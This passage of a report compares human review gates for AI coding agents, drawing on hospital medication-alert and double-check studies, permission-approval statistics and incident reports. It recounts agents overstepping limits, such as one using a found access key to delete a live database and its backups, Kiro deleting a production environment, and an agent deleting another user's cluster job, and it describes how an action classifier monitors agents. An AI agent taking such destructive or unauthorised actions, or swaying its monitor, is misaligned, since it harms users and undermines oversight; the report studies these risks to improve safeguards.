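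Most of the overrides seem to have been right. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of them and took no action on 96.8%. They recommended a change in the other 453 cases, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations. If the remaining overrides were similar, about 1,070 of the 33,888 overrides needed correction. Prescribers had accepted 4,521 alerts, so if every acceptance prevented a mistake, their detection rate was about 81%. The true rate is probably lower, because some accepted alerts may have been false alarms and the pharmacists may have missed some bad overrides. Even so, prescribers who override 88% of alerts can still have a fairly high detection rate.

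The software's main fault was in how it decided that two drugs overlapped. It raised an alert if a doctor prescribed them within seven days of each other, even if the patient had stopped one before starting the other. Half of the alerts concerned two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Taking both at once can cause serious bleeding, but doctors often replace one with the other. The pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found only 88 patients, about 1%, who were still due to receive both, and doctors corrected all 88 cases.

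For the anticoagulant alerts, the loss *L* in the formula for the value of a review was large but the chance of error *p* was small, and the severity label reflected only the loss. Other "very severe" alerts deserved much more attention. For example, when doctors overrode the alert for the epilepsy drug valproate and a carbapenem antibiotic, pharmacists recommended a change in 16% of the cases they reviewed. A prescriber who had learned from the anticoagulant alerts that "very severe" usually meant a false alarm could easily have dismissed this alert too.

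Missing information about the patient caused many other unnecessary alerts. The Leuven software warned about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm without checking whether the patient's heart trace was normal or whether the doctor had arranged another one. In the Swedish records, 41 alerts needed no action because the patient took at least one of the drugs only occasionally.

Prescribers may also be managing the danger already. Twenty of the class C alerts in Sweden involved warfarin, and all 20 patients were already having their blood clotting tested regularly. The alert stays on the screen while both drugs are on the patient's list, so the doctor sees it again at every visit. Repeated correct warnings can teach people to ignore them, just as false alarms can.

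At Bayview, prescribers had to click a "Details" button to see how severe an interaction was. The alert itself named only the two categories of drug, and allergy, duplicate and interaction warnings all appeared in the same font and colour. Hospitals and database vendors disagree about which interactions are severe, but at Bayview a busy prescriber would have been unlikely to notice even an accurate rating.

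The booking company could make the same mistake by requiring approval for every command that deletes a database, since most of the requests might concern harmless test copies. The approval rule would work better if it also checked whether the database was live and had a recent backup. Doctors in Leuven asked for similar refinements to their alerts. Of the 34 who wrote comments in a survey, seven wanted a time window suited to each interaction and seven wanted the software to use patient details. Even so, 88% of the 173 doctors whose answers the researchers analysed rated the alerts moderately to very useful.

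### When a second nurse must check

Some hospitals require a second person to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This resembles a consequence gate when it applies to selected high-risk drugs, and it should be stronger than an alert because the second person did not prepare the dose. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, tested whether it reduces errors. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to identify errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

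Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, or 69%. The nurses almost always complied, but the second nurse rarely worked independently.

| Check performed where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed": the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

A primed check might begin with the first nurse saying, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" The second nurse then has an answer to agree with before doing the calculation. An auditor looking for two signatures would find them on most of the forms but could not tell whether the check was primed or independent.

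Where policy required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high when a double check was done (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with either a useful reduction or none. There were only 36 independent checks, so the study provides almost no evidence about their effect.

Nurses could decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they asked for a second check on 26%. The odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for those doses as for the rest (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help. But they may also have asked when the ward was quiet, which could itself reduce errors. The intervals for required and optional checks overlap so much that the study does not establish that optional checks work better.

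Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital that required fewer checks could give nurses time to do each one independently, but only if it kept other work from filling that time.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that nurses on children's wards felt pressure to treat the check as a formality, and it describes the primed checks observed there as "performative at best". The wards had too few staff and too little time for independent checks, and some nurses thought them unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning will usually be correct, but it misses any error already present on Wednesday.

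*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and how hospitals have tried to prevent this. Common reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Many researchers count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not the nurse checked independently. The review recommends requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing the staff and time to do them properly.

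There is still little good evidence on whether double-checking reduces errors. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses complied.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is weak evidence against limiting double checks to dangerous drugs. Of the 35 units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 that checked all drugs and nine of the 24 that had no double check. Checking dangerous drugs is unlikely to have caused more errors than checking nothing. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units with targeted checks may have been better at noticing and reporting errors.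 The comparison did not adjust for such differences.

### Losing skill when a machine does the work

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise an error, and people may lose that skill if a machine does most of the work. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants. An operator who monitors an automatic process must still be able to diagnose a fault and take control, but physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has spent years watching a reliable machine may therefore perform like a beginner in an emergency.

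Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to acting. An operator who has been controlling the process already knows its condition, but one who takes over after an alarm must first work out what has happened.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this kind of loss among doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths. The date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after the doctors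 had become used to it.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

The number of examinations had also risen, from 795 to 1,382, between two periods of about the same length. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

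The results from days when the AI was on are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before the AI was introduced, although the drop from before its introduction was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so any harm to patients may have been smaller than the main result suggests.

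Sánchez found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. Other endoscopists have since reported that detection did not decline during long-term use, with no sign of lost skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be redirecting their effort, for example by concentrating on exposing the whole lining of the bowel while the AI looks for growths. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń's team said that it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

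### Seeing only the hard cases

Bainbridge's argument suggests that a gate that approves every routine case without review could weaken the reviewers it depends on, because they get less practice and may lose their sense of what normal work looks like. An accountant who sees only unusual invoices may find it harder to notice that one differs from the supplier's usual bills.

How much this matters depends on which work the gate sends to people. A gate based on novelty is more likely to leave them with the hard cases, because it passes work that resembles what the system has done before. High-stakes work is not always difficult. Many of the booking company's 50 high-stakes changes a day would be simple, so its engineers would still see plenty of ordinary work on the card-payment system, but much less of the rest of the software.

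A type gate would keep people reviewing more routine AI output, but if AI writes nearly all the code, engineers lose practice at writing it under either gate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the skill to oversee them. The nurses' double checks also suggest that after a long series of familiar, correct items, reviewers can end up signing off without really checking.

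The booking company could use some of its spare review time on a random sample of routine changes. This would keep its engineers familiar with ordinary work and help the company estimate what its gate misses. For a few of those changes, an engineer could write a solution before seeing the agent's version, which would exercise more of the skill than reading alone.

None of these hospital studies compared reviewers who saw only hard cases with reviewers who saw a mixture, so the best mixture is unknown. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practice with the AI switched off, and that hospitals measure their performance with and without it separately. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, ordinary work without it was not enough to prevent this, and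 the hospitals would have discovered the problem only by measuring unaided performance separately.

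## Records and incident reports from AI coding agents

Coding agents can log each permission request and the user's answer, much as prescribing software logs alerts. In 2026 some makers changed their agents to ask about far fewer actions and published figures on how people had been answering. These records cover many more decisions than the experiments do, but the companies that sell the agents collected most of the records, so independent surveys and accident reports are a useful check.

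### From asking each time to a classifier

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. This was close to a type gate, because an engineer at the booking company could run the software's tests at any time, while the agent had to wait for permission to run the same tests. It was not strictly a type gate, because the agent could read the project's files without asking.

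In March 2026 Anthropic described a replacement called *auto mode*, which handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. They also let through narrow exceptions that the user has set, such as running a code formatter.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the project's version history lets someone undo the edit.
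3. The classifier described earlier judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its rules tell it to block actions that destroy data for good, send data to outsiders, weaken security or interfere with systems that other people share.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person.

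In one example from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job could belong to somebody else.

Auto mode is a consequence gate, but only for agents. If an engineer types the reversed deletion command by hand, the classifier doesn't check it. Auto mode also gives most of the review to a machine. Under the booking company's consequence gate, a second engineer looks at every deletion. In auto mode, the classifier either allows the deletion or makes the agent try something else, and a person may not see either decision.

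The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from its input so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In this respect the check is more independent than most of the nurses' double checks, but without the explanations the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job's number in a search or made it up.

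Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How other makers draw the line

Cursor's agent works in a similar order. Lists of permitted commands and a *sandbox*, a restricted area where commands can do little damage, handle most actions, and a classifier screens the rest. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it screens. The agent can often find another way to proceed, so only about 7% of conversations include an interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many harmful actions get through.

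Makers of coding agents have set different rules for even the simplest actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rules of six agents before auto mode became Claude Code's default. The table shows how each agent's rules handled file changes made with its built-in tools.

| Agent | File inside the project | File elsewhere on the computer |
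|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Blocks |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks |

Most of these rules use the file's location as a rough guide to consequence. They do not cover commands that the agent runs in the *shell*, the text interface for controlling a computer, so an agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could often delete it with a shell command. Makers added filters for dangerous commands, but a filter that looks for the usual delete command misses a short Python program that does the same thing.

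Michael and Roesner compared the permission systems of five commercial agents. According to a summary of that work by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model, and they could see or control little of how the model decided.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Anthropic interprets the approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and the rejected plans as a sign that people examine some requests more closely.

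Plans and commands differ too much for the gap in their rejection rates to show how carefully people review each. People reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, even if the proposed one is safe and would work. A command usually carries out something the user has already asked for, so the user has less reason to object. A plan also comes at a natural pause and is written in ordinary language, while command prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line.

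Like a hospital's override rate, the approval rate means little without the base rate. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

Users' settings show more clearly that the old permission prompts had stopped working as designed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share that allowed any command at 5%. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

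These users already ran some commands without any check, so they were no longer choosing between a person checking everything and a classifier checking the risky part. Auto mode suspends their broadest rules, so it can restore a check on some of those commands. A company that adopts a strict type gate should therefore find out how many of its engineers have set up ways to bypass it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

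Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored seven out of ten for severity. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

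Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the danger of the work, so this was not a trial. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and the classifier will look better than it is. Manual approval could also look less safe than careful review is if some of the harmful commands ran under a user's broad allow-rule.

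The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each group its monitoring flagged. If it flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode, despite the lower percentage among flagged sessions. The figures are consistent with a useful classifier, but they can't show how much harm it prevented.

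Vorwerck's examples also include people who add their own checks on consequential actions. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro personally checks the comments the agent writes on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples do not show how common such checks are.

### Eight calls in a thousand

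*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) gives the best available figure for how much work a consequence gate would leave for people. It covered 998,481 *tool calls*, the individual actions that agents take through software, made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls.

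A gate that held only irreversible calls for human review would stop eight of every 1,000. At one minute per check, reviewing those eight would take eight minutes, compared with 16 hours and 40 minutes for all 1,000. Spending half an hour on each of the eight would still take about three-quarters less time than checking every call for a minute.

The gate would first have to identify those eight irreversible calls. Suppose it catches 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A person would review about 17 calls per 1,000, about seven of them irreversible. That is still a small workload, but 800 irreversible calls in every million would go through without review.

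The eight are not necessarily the most dangerous. Some will be as harmless as the booking company's newsletter, while a faulty change that takes its checkout offline for an afternoon is reversible but very expensive. Adding high-stakes calls to the gate would increase the workload, but the study's risk scores can't be used to estimate by how much, because they only rank actions against one another.

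The figures are approximate. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the calls one at a time, so the study could not detect harm that builds up over several steps, and some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests. When Anthropic checked the labels, it found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit on the share of calls with a person involved. The study does not report whether the calls without a person were spread evenly, but if they were, at least two of the eight irreversible calls had nobody involved.

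People seemed to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, but a company whose complex tasks were also its risky ones would want roughly the opposite pattern.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The same study tracked how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

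Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Users interrupted to add missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

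Watching an agent works when a mistake takes time to develop or somebody can reverse it. An engineer who sees the agent redesigning the wrong page can stop it after five minutes and lose little, but has no time to interrupt a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

### What developers say they check

Independent researchers have found a similar gap between wanting a consequence gate and using one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, but 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review.

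Developers distinguished somewhat by risk. The share who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved requests this way more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

People who read code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Reading the finished code may not reveal what the agent did along the way, since a command that copies a password to an outside server, for example, can leave the code unchanged.

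Wu and colleagues also asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. If each developer decides when to supervise, one may closely watch a risky task that another doesn't check at all, so a company that wants consistent checks on its payment code probably has to set the rule itself.

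The survey relied on volunteers, most of whom lived in the United States, to report their own behaviour. It is also unclear what "close review" meant to each person. Someone who approves a familiar command after a glance may be making a sensible choice.

An experiment gives another reason not to leave the rules to each user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of supervising the same simulated day of an agent's work. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others answered only the requests a model passed to them. A third group wrote four rules in advance, which set whether actions in each category of consequence would run, stop or need approval. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

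In their summary of the 113-participant study, Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked fewer of those seven than either alternative did. People also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

This comes closer than any of the hospital trials to comparing a consequence gate with review of everything an agent does, and the consequence gate did worse. But 18 requests are too few to cause fatigue, which is the main argument against reviewing everything. The outcome also measured whether an action exceeded the task, not how much harm it did, so a user who knowingly allowed harmless overreaching actions would have scored badly. The model, however, had passed on all seven overreaching actions for review, which a real classifier could not be relied on to do.

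### Lost files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public complaints, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing file access when checks failed. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be undone.

Shortcomings in the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the action ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to build a project can look routine even if the project includes a malicious component that reads the user's private keys. A more attentive reviewer would still miss this because the prompt shows the command but not its effects.

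Some effects of a command are visible only to someone who knows the shell well. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde). The shell reads that character as the user's home folder, so the command deleted the folder. Either gate, by component type or by consequence, could have sent this command to a person, who would then have had to notice the tilde.

Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' actions easier to reverse. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to inspect. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

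The ability to undo an action lowers the loss *L* in the formula for the value of a review, so fewer actions need a check before they run. An email or a leaked password can't be recalled, so the system still has to ask before the agent opens sensitive files. The booking company could make deletions reversible by having its deletion command hide records for 30 days before erasing them.

### Amazon's two accounts

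The dispute over Amazon's outages shows how difficult it can be to learn from incidents. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* traces the reported rule on senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. The note also described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes.

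Amazon denies that there was such a rule and that AI-written code played any part in the outages. It says its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never took effect, but neither side has said so.

Later accounts often left out the disagreement. A summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), is labeled as AI-generated and attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's denial about the code but presents the extra sign-off as fact. A researcher who counted entries in such sources would overestimate the evidence for a type gate.

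The largest outage, which Amazon attributed to a faulty software release, stopped customers from paying or seeing prices for nearly six hours. A consequence gate on the checkout system would have sent that release to a reviewer. A type gate would have done so only if AI had helped write the release, and Amazon says it had not. In the case of the engineer who followed an AI tool's outdated advice, a consequence gate would have helped only if the change affected a system on the gate's list, and Amazon has not named the system.

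### The environment that an agent deleted

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the tool was unavailable for 13 hours. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that, according to employees, the agent had the same permissions as its operator and nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

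Amazon calls the event brief and extremely limited. It affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions and led to no customer enquiries. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, not AI. The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to an AI tool, but Amazon says no such outage happened.

Both gates would have sent this action to a person for review, since an AI agent proposed it and it destroyed a live system. The two sides disagree about whether AI was to blame, but that matters little to the choice of gate. If Amazon is right that an engineer could have done the same by hand, a consequence gate would have covered that case too. Neither account shows whether a second engineer would have understood what Kiro was about to do and rejected it.

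### Deletions in seconds

In April 2026 a Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS. He reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups.

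Requiring human approval for every agent action, or just for deleting live data, would have paused the agent before the deletion. Also requiring approval for the use of unfamiliar keys could have paused it one step earlier. But a rule that allowed deletions without approval whenever a backup existed would have failed, because the agent could delete the backup too. The booking company should count a backup as making a deletion reversible only if the agent cannot reach it.

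A deletion reported in September 2026 would have been harder to sort. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly removed 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, so a command to empty a folder can also delete files stored elsewhere.

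A type gate would have sent the command to a person, who might have seen only a request to delete an unimportant folder. A consequence gate that assessed the command by its wording could have approved it for the same reason. Either the reviewer or the gate would have needed a list of the files the command would actually remove to catch it. A simple limit, such as asking before any command deletes more than 1,000 files, would also have worked if the software could count the files in advance.

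### Why hindsight favours every gate

Once the cause of an accident is known, it is easy to find a review gate that would have covered it. A gate that sends every action to human review would have covered all of these accidents, but it would have prevented them only if reviewers had recognized the dangerous actions. The testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers would have done so. The incident reports also don't show how many harmless actions the same gate would have stopped at other times.

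Reports of near misses would help, because they show what a gate stops as well as what it lets through. Anthropic has published three. In one, its classifier stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. But Anthropic picked these cases to show the classifier working, and they have the same weakness as the accidents, since three successes don't show how many similar actions got through.

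News reports and incident databases also select incidents by component type. Journalists write about an agent that deletes a database because an agent did it, and AI incident databases leave out incidents that don't involve AI. If the booking company's engineer ran the command with the reversed date and erased paying customers' records, the accident would probably appear in none of these sources. The sources therefore can't show whether agents cause more of this damage than people do, which a company would need to know before reviewing agents' work more than its engineers'.
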